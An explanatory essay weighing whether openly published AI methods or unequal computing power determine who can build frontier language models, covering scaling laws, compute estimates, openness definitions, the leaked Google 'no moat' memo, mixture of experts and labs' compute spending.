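# Open algorithms, computing power and who can build capable AI

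## What goes into an AI system, and what "open" and "level" can mean

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of what they know. The Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly every current chatbot, appeared in an open research paper in 2017, and the basic procedure for training neural networks is decades older. Anyone can read the papers, and free software implements much of what they describe. Yet the most capable models come from a small number of companies with enormous computing budgets. Some people who follow the industry think published methods let any able newcomer compete. Others think computing power determines who leads, whatever anyone publishes. A third group thinks new methods still determine who leads, because a good enough idea can substitute for a great deal of hardware. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "open" and "level"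 to mean several different things, which are easier to distinguish once it is clear what building a model involves.

### Inputs and stages

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns during training until the system predicts text well.

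*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to building an AI system, and adds the people who know how to combine them. An algorithm, or method, is a procedure for building or training a model. Examples are the architecture (how the network's layers connect) and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights after each error). Data is the text, code and images the model learns from. Compute is both the arithmetic and the specialised chips that perform it.

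These inputs spread in different ways. A second developer can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a finished model without taking anything away from the first, whereas a chip does one job at a time and its owner can stop others from using it. Sastry and colleagues stress this contrast because they want governments to regulate AI through hardware, but it holds whatever one thinks of that proposal. Skilled people fall in between because nobody can copy them, but they can take what they know to a new employer.

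In the design stage, the developer chooses the size and shape of the network, the training data, and how often to use each piece of data. During pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, and the optimizer adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or carry out particular tasks. It does this partly through imitation of good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer then deploys the model.

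A *recipe* is the full set of choices behind a model: architecture, optimizer, settings, data mixture and the order of the stages. Two teams can use the same published architecture and optimizer and still produce models of quite different quality, because one mixed its data or set its learning rate better. So a developer can publish every algorithm it uses and still keep most of its recipe private.

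### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The usual way to estimate it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study from OpenAI. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

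$$C \approx 6ND$$

A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The rule agrees well with official figures. For example, the European Union's guidelines list 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and 6ND gives the same number. The EU counts a model as general-purpose only above 10²³ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, so the 7-billion-parameter model falls just short.

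The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which was small for the short passages that Kaplan and colleagues used but grows with passage length. Repeated data counts each time the model reads it, as in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), so four passes over 500 billion tokens take as much computation as one pass over 2 trillion. The result covers a single pretraining run and excludes earlier trial runs, failures and post-training.

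### What a scaling law states

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, parameters or data grow. The error is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve through the results. The loss falls quite predictably with more compute, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

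Each further improvement takes steeply more compute. In the curves fitted by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, given ample data. Ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute, if the trend held that far.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula that separates the sources of error:

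$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If a developer enlarges only the model, the third term soon makes up most of the remaining avoidable error, and if they add only data, the second term does.

This affects how a developer should spend a fixed compute budget. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion.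 Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. The improvement came from dividing the same compute better between model size and data, which any developer could do once the paper was published.

The fitted numbers in any scaling law depend on the dataset and training recipe. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* fits the same formula to two versions of one web dataset, and E is 1.84 for the ordinary version and 1.69 for the more heavily filtered one. Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes "performance", a hard metric such as loss, from "capabilities", such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly with scale, while capabilities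 can appear abruptly and are harder to forecast.

### Putting a number on a better method

Chinchilla shows that a better method can improve performance as much as more compute would. The *compute-equivalent gain* of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If method A needs 30 units of compute to reach some level of performance and method B needs 10, the gain from switching to B is 3. For a developer using A, switching to B helps as much as tripling its compute and staying with A.

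In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues used the measure to compare improvements made after pretraining. For a model trained with compute C and then improved, they estimated the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match its performance, and divided C′ by C.

The single number is convenient but can mislead, partly because it depends on the test. InstructGPT was OpenAI's early effort to train a language model to follow instructions, using human demonstrations and preferences. The extra training used about 0.3% of the original compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions but found no gain on many other language benchmarks, so the figure does not mean the model was 3,900 times better in general.

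The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced in language modelling. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one that took more compute to reach. An improvement whose gain changes with scale is *scale-dependent*, and a figure for it means little unless the scale is also given.

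### Degrees of openness

Duane O'Brien heads the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software. He makes the broadest claim for openness in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026), writing that every model in the headlines, open or closed, rests on openly shared research and open source code. He is an advocate, but this claim about the foundations of AI models is hard to dispute. Beyond those foundations, a developer can release a great deal or nothing.

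If the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier publishes only a paper about the method, readers learn that the idea works and roughly how. They must still write the software, find good settings, assemble 2 trillion tokens and pay for 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer also releases the training code, readers no longer have to write the software, and the code resolves many ambiguities in the paper. Code that only runs the finished model is different and gives them much less. With *open weights*, anyone can download the trained parameters and then run the model or train it further, whether or not the data and code are public. With the full recipe, including the data, an outsider can rebuild the model from scratch, change one part of the recipe and see the effect.

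These don't fit on a single scale, because weights and recipes provide different things. Open weights give people the result of the compute without much of the knowledge behind it, which makes them the better option for someone who wants to use a capable model. Pilz and colleagues accordingly treat the release of weights as a way for others to get past the investment barrier. A full recipe provides the knowledge someone needs to learn to build a capable model, but they would still have to pay for the compute.

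The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". That includes where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where to get whatever is obtainable. Developers do not always have to release the data itself. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared, and requiring full data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Critics answer that without all the data nobody can fully reproduce a system or check it.

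In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 approved a four-step scale of openness for AI. "Weights available" means the weights can be downloaded under a licence that restricts their use, and "open weights" means they have a true open source licence. "Open source AI" also requires the training code and normally the data. The data can be left out only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, according to the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped with the drafting. "Open source AI with open data" requires the data without exception.

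Most prominent releases stop well short of that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. (The ten criteria printed beside the count come from the Initiative's older software definition, which has no data requirement.) Sixteen is a small sample, and Mozilla chose which releases were notable. Some complete releases exist. Volunteers who tested the AI definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, among others. The later Olmo 3, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, was released with all its data, code, weights, logs and methods, according to Interconnects AI, a newsletter whose author works at Ai2, the institute that built it. So a newcomer can study a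 complete recipe, but rarely that of one of the best-known open models.

### Level for whom, and for what

"Level" is also ambiguous. It can mean that anyone can get the knowledge, because the papers are free and no licence or guild restricts access. It can also mean that people of equal skill have similar chances of success, which is a far stronger claim. If two equally able teams have the same papers and code but one has ten times the compute, the field is level in the first sense. By the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, though, the team with more compute still reaches a loss about 11% lower.

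Better methods do not automatically change this, even when everybody gets them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less compute, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of compute yields better performance, including for developers who already have a lot of it. Suppose a compute-rich developer, one with frontier-level compute, has 100 units and a compute-poor one has 10. Someone then publishes a method that makes compute 10 times as effective at both scales. The poorer developer can now build what previously took 100 units, which is a real advance, but the richer one can build what would have taken 1,000, so the ratio between them is still 10 to 1.

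Whether the poorer developer has succeeded depends on its goal, and debates about openness often conflate three goals. The first is to reproduce a capability that an earlier model already had. This target is fixed, and the access effect is mainly what brings it within reach. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The second goal is to follow closely behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Because the frontier moves, success depends on how soon new methods leak or are published and how much compute they take to apply. Mozilla puts the lag of open-weight models at a little over four months, though the companies behind such models are not necessarily poor. The third goal is to lead the frontier.

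The answer may well differ for each, even when everyone has the same papers. Leading is the hardest case for a newcomer, because there is no finished model to imitate and the incumbents have read everything too. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a method with a gain of about 10 that the leader lacks, and would have to keep it secret, since publishing it would restore the old gap. Pilz and colleagues allow an exception for tasks that have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, and in work like that a tenfold advantage in compute no longer brings a worthwhile improvement.

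## The view that the methods are old, published and open to all

People who think any able team can compete in AI usually begin by pointing out that some of the ideas were published more than thirty years ago. They argue that if nobody owns the methods, the methods can't give anyone a lasting lead, and a newcomer who reads carefully starts close to the incumbents.

### Where the parts came from

Backpropagation, the procedure behind the backward pass in training, uses a calculation that the mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published in 1970. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, that networks can use backpropagation to learn useful internal features. Next-word prediction, the task of pretraining, goes back at least to 1951, when Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of an English text to measure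 how predictable the language is. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word.

Attention lets a network weigh the other words in a passage as it processes each word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for machine translation in 2014, as an addition to a network that read text one word at a time. The Transformer of 2017 kept attention but could process a whole training passage at once. Mixture of experts divides parts of a network into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues proposed it in 1991.

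In 1992, Ronald Williams described the basic version of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the kind used in post-training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil did this in 2006 and called it model compression. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named it distillation in 2015.

This list makes the field look older than it is. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 published pretraining methods behind two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only two of the 36 are older than the Transformer, and 21 date from 2022 to 2024. Many of the recent ones are unglamorous, such as doing arithmetic with fewer digits or dividing a model among thousands of chips. The catalogue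 leans towards recent work, because developers cite what they changed and rarely cite backpropagation, but the methods it lists are still published and mostly not old.

Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 methods to companies and seven to academic researchers. The supply of public methods therefore depends heavily on firms that could stop publishing them, and a catalogue of open models cannot show what closed developers already keep secret.

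### How long a good algorithm waits

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, tried to measure how long an idea waits for its moment. His short essay, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), takes six famous advances and asks how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time. His dates give these ages in years:

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
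| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects in images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

The algorithms behind the breakthroughs were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the bottleneck and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be published. This supports the view that algorithms are common property, since a newcomer in most of these years could have found the relevant algorithm in a library.

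Wissner-Gross's comparison is weaker than it looks. It covers "the most publicized AI advances" of thirty years, and Wissner-Gross gave no rule for picking them. They are all successes, so the comparison leaves out cases where a good algorithm and a good dataset were both available but no advance followed.

The dating is a bigger problem. He says that the winner used "a variant" of the old algorithm in five of the six cases, but he counts from the original algorithm's date. DeepMind's Atari program combined Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, with a deep neural network, and DeepMind first published that combination in 2013. GoogLeNet's architecture was new in 2014. If these two cases are dated from the version that won, the Atari algorithm's age drops from 23 years to two and GoogLeNet's from 25 to zero, and the average for all six falls from 18 to about ten and a half.

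He dates the datasets, by contrast, from their latest versions. Watson's documents came partly from Project Gutenberg, which began in 1971, but he counts from an update the year before the contest. The Atari games were mostly decades old, but he counts from the release of the software that packaged them for researchers. Dating algorithms from their earliest forerunners and datasets from their latest versions will produce a gap whether or not data was the bottleneck.

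Even if he is right about data, that doesn't obviously help newcomers. Google built its translation system on 1.8 trillion tokens from its own web and news pages, a dataset that rivals could not have obtained from a public source.

### Llama 3 405B, a plain design near the frontier

Among language models, the best example for this view is Llama 3 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes it as a standard dense Transformer with minor adaptations. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, unlike in a mixture of experts. The architecture differs little from that of the first two Llama generations, and Meta's researchers credit the improvement mainly to more and better data and a larger training run.

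The model makes four small changes to Llama 2's design. It shares some of the stored results of attention between parts of the network, which saves memory when it generates text. A mask stops it from attending across unrelated documents in the same training sequence, and a changed setting in the encoding of word positions helps with long passages. Its larger vocabulary raises the average token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters of English, so the same number of tokens covers about 24% more text.

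Post-training was also simple. Meta's team fine-tuned the model on good examples, had it generate several answers and kept the best, and applied direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They avoided more complex reinforcement learning because it tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that Meta used published scaling laws to choose the size of its largest model. Meta trained small models using up to 10²² FLOP each, fitted a curve to the results, and extrapolated it to a run with 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of them. The curve gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion.

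Meta's own tests put the result close to the best closed models of the day:

| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |

A later analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable to Llama 3 405B. It combined four benchmarks of that period into a score on which the best result counts as 100. Llama 3 405B scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Seven weeks after Meta released its model, OpenAI advanced the frontier with o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

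Still, the model is good evidence that in mid-2024 developers didn't need a secret architecture to come close to the best models, though it is weak evidence that anyone could have done so. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the flagship, almost 50 times as much as for the largest Llama 2, and ran the training on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small team with the same paper would have had the design but not the computing power to train it at that size.

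### Recipes and software to download

Llama 3 is one of a series of public recipes. In nearly every year from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to Ai2's OLMo 2, a developer published a recipe that combined the improvements circulating at the time. GPT-2's recipe was only loosely open, because OpenAI withheld the training text and outsiders had to assemble a substitute. Ai2 published everything for OLMo 2, including the learning rates for a series of small models on which other teams can test changes with little compute.

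Anyone can compare the two recipes and see that the later one encodes word order better, uses different normalisation (the rescaling of signals between layers) and activation functions (the simple non-linear steps inside each layer), and makes training steadier. Barnett dates three of the main changes to 2019, 2020 and 2021. Researchers can also train models with both recipes and measure how much the changes helped.

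The software is free as well. PyTorch, which Meta's researchers first released, carries out backpropagation automatically, so a student can define a new network in a few dozen lines and train it without deriving gradients by hand. Large models need additional software because one chip cannot hold them. Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits individual weight matrices across chips, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed divides up the optimizer's records so that each chip doesn't have to store a full copy. Nine of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue are of this kind, and PyTorch now includes one of them.

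A public body can use such tools to build a language model from start to finish. Mozilla cites a Swiss consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

Meta's engineers started with free tools and adapted them to the company's scale. Existing software for pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different chips, restricted the batch sizes they could use and distributed memory use and work unevenly across chips, so they rewrote the schedule. They also modified NCCL, Nvidia's library for passing data between chips, because it was too slow on a network as large as theirs.

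Faulty chips interrupted training 148 times, and failures of the chips' memory interrupted it another 72 times. Even after tuning, the hardware did useful arithmetic at only 38% to 43% of its theoretical peak. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains much of this engineering work in detail, but readers still have to do it themselves.

### The memo about moats

The best-known statement of the openness view came from inside Google, which stood to lose if it was true. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer there, circulated an internal document arguing that open developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. It leaked a month later, and Fortune (2023) identified him as its author. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text for SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. A moat, in business slang, is an advantage that keeps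 competitors out.

Sernau's evidence was the six weeks after the weights of LLaMA, Meta's first language model of that name, leaked to the public on 3 March 2023. Ten days later hobbyists could fine-tune it to follow instructions within hours on a single gaming card. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

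$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

With d = 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. By 19 March a group of universities had produced Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, for $300. On 3 April Berkeley released Koala, which was made for $100. People preferred Koala or had no preference in more than half of the comparisons with ChatGPT.

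Sernau argued from this that cheap improvements accumulate, because one person can add dialogue to a model and the next can add reasoning. Fast work on small models would therefore beat slow work on giant ones. Secrecy would not help, since researchers who leave take what they know with them. Customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

But nearly all of his examples started from LLaMA, an expensive model whose pretraining Meta had paid for. The $100 and the $300 covered only the adjustments to it. His one clear exception was a set of models that the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch. These beat earlier open copies of GPT-3, a model from 2020, so they met the first of the three goals, reproducing an earlier capability.

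He also overestimated how close the small models had come. He wrote that the best were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". But Cloutier and colleagues give GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, a score of 75.7, and Llama 2 70B, a later and much larger open model, only 39.9.

Three years later, his forecast that open models would catch up quickly has held up best. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, with each new era, open models have taken about half as long to match the era's first closed model. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But each era has begun with a closed developer jumping ahead. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 outscores Anthropic's Fable 5 on the researchers' combined benchmark, but the researchers still prefer Fable for their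 daily work and warn that developers can train models to do well on public tests.

Sernau was wrong about customers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, closed providers took 96% of model revenue between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Usage has since shifted heavily towards open-weight models, and Mozilla counts eight of them among the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026. But open models are cheap, so their large share of tokens doesn't necessarily bring a large share of revenue. Cloutier and colleagues put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, a closed provider, above $65 billion.

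The prediction about small models has proved the least accurate. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed configuration for serving it uses 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one such chip trails the top of the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests, by 23 points. The open models that keep pace with the frontier are also very large, and hobbyists with laptops don't build them.

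The phrase is still in use. In *OpenAI's lead is dwindling fast* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of OpenAI, argues that the company can have no moat because everybody is building the same thing. He points to its shrinking market share. This is some evidence that the leaders cannot keep one another out, but customers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic or Google are moving to another developer with a lot of computing power.

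### Mixture of experts, from 1991 to general use

The main objection to the whole view is that an idea may be available to try long before anyone has a version that works at scale, as happened with mixture of experts.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the idea in 1991 on small networks that learned to tell vowels apart. A gate selected which expert should handle each input. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put a version with thousands of experts into a language model, which was still an LSTM rather than a Transformer. Their gate switched on only a few experts for each token, so the model could have up to 137 billion parameters without a proportional increase in the arithmetic per token.

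Large versions were hard to train. Early in training, the gate may by chance send more tokens to a few experts. Those experts then train more and improve, so the gate sends them even more tokens, and the other experts go to waste. The experts also sit on different chips, so the chips holding the popular ones become overloaded while others sit idle, and every token has to travel across the network to its experts and back. The usual remedy was to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss. But a strong penalty pushes the model to spread tokens evenly even when that makes its predictions worse.

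In 2024 Meta's researchers had all of these papers and 16,000 chips, but they chose a dense Transformer for Llama 3 rather than a mixture-of-experts model, to keep training as stable as possible. Others had already made mixture-of-experts work, including the French company Mistral, whose Mixtral 8x22B appears in Meta's comparison tables, but Meta was evidently unwilling to risk its largest training run on it.

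Barnett dates two of DeepSeek's refinements to 2024. The first, from January, uses more and smaller experts. The second, from August, removes the penalty for uneven use of experts. Instead, the system slightly lowers an expert's score in the gate if it has recently received too many tokens, and raises it if it has received too few. DeepSeek-V3 used both refinements in December.

Meta adopted mixture of experts in the next generation, Llama 4, as *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) records. According to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026), the technique was widely used in open-weight models by July 2026, partly because American restrictions on advanced chips had pushed Chinese developers towards efficient designs.

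Defenders of the openness view can fairly reply that DeepSeek published its refinements too. A team that starts today can use the 2024 version as well as the 1991 one and skip most of the failures in between. But for much of those 33 years, the published idea was of little use to anyone without the engineers and hardware to make it work, and the teams that made it work benefited first.

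## The view that computing power decides who leads

People who think computing power decides who leads can accept nearly everything in the openness view, including that the methods are public, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If every serious developer has read the same papers, the papers can't explain why some developers are ahead. The explanation has to be something that developers have in unequal amounts and can't copy.

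A line of arithmetic shows what the argument depends on. Let C be the compute a developer has and g the efficiency with which its methods use that compute. The leader's overall advantage over a follower is then

$$\frac{g_{\text{leader}}}{g_{\text{follower}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{leader}}}{C_{\text{follower}}}$$

On this view, the first ratio stays near 1 because developers publish methods and departing employees take the rest to their next jobs. The second ratio can be 10 or more and stay there. The view would be wrong if leaders owed their position mainly to secret methods, or if followers regularly became efficient enough to make up for having less hardware.

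### The bitter lesson

Arguments for this view usually start from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin. Most researchers, he wrote, work as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, and much more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Methods that can use the extra compute then overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

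His examples include chess, where many researchers wanted programs that understood the game as people do, but Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

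People often cite Sutton's essay for a stronger claim than he made. He compared kinds of methods over decades, as compute got cheaper for everyone, including newcomers. His argument doesn't show that a developer with ten times as many chips as its rivals will beat them this year. That conclusion also requires assuming that they all use about equally good general methods. The winning methods in his examples also had to be invented. Someone had to think of learning from self-play before anyone could apply more compute to it, so people who believe in new methods can cite the essay too.

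The scaling laws support the claim about developers better, since they relate loss to compute for a given recipe at a given time. But a developer keeps an advantage in compute only if others can't easily get the same amount.

### Why compute can be withheld

Economists call a good *excludable* if its owner can stop other people from using it, as the owner of a chip can. Chips are easier to withhold because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits, and supply responds slowly to demand.

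The slow supply of computing power affects even rich developers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion worth of short-term capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this capacity costs the company significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic attributed most of that quarter's operating loss to these purchases.

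Governments can also withhold compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has argued for keeping the restrictions. It estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

*Huawei Horinger*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an idea of what Chinese companies can build with domestic chips. Epoch AI, which tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. According to the institute's *Our latest work*, that is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

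Export rules don't completely cut Chinese developers off from computing power, though. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese developers can also rent chips through cloud services. Where export rules don't apply, anyone with enough money can buy or rent compute, so the main barrier is often capital. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a newcomer with a few billion dollars could try to buy or rent some of that.

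Sastry and colleagues also admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses more compute than older kinds of AI, biases them towards finding compute important, though some specialised systems do impressive things with much less. They add that the inventors of the Transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers already had, which suggests that hardware alone doesn't explain progress in AI.

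### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the most careful recent case for this view. It begins with the fact that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, put together. Epoch AI has published the figures behind the comparison, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Zhipu AI, first six months |
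|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Total | 6,800 | 180 | 192 |
| Total at an annual rate | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |

At annual rates, Anthropic's total computing budget was about 11 times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. For research and training alone, the ratio was about 7 to 1, because Anthropic uses a good part of its budget to serve its far larger number of users. But the two Chinese companies can't use each other's chips, and individually, Anthropic's total was about 28 times MiniMax's and 18 times Zhipu's.

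The figures are also not equally reliable. MiniMax and Zhipu had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, but Epoch AI took Anthropic's figures from press reports of the company's late-2025 projections and calls its estimates somewhat speculative. A dollar may also buy different amounts of compute in China and the United States.

Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Nolan puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at about $895 billion, most of them for compute and infrastructure.

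Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft, which build data centers, together spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Chinese developers can't match this spending from sales. The six leading ones earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

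There are large differences among the leaders too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
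| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 |

Nine months later, Anthropic was about level with OpenAI, although it should have been clearly behind if compute settled the order among these five. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's model was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Compute use may have changed in the meantime, but the comparison suggests that differences of less than a factor of two are a poor guide to who comes first. The view seems stronger as a claim about who can compete at the frontier at all.

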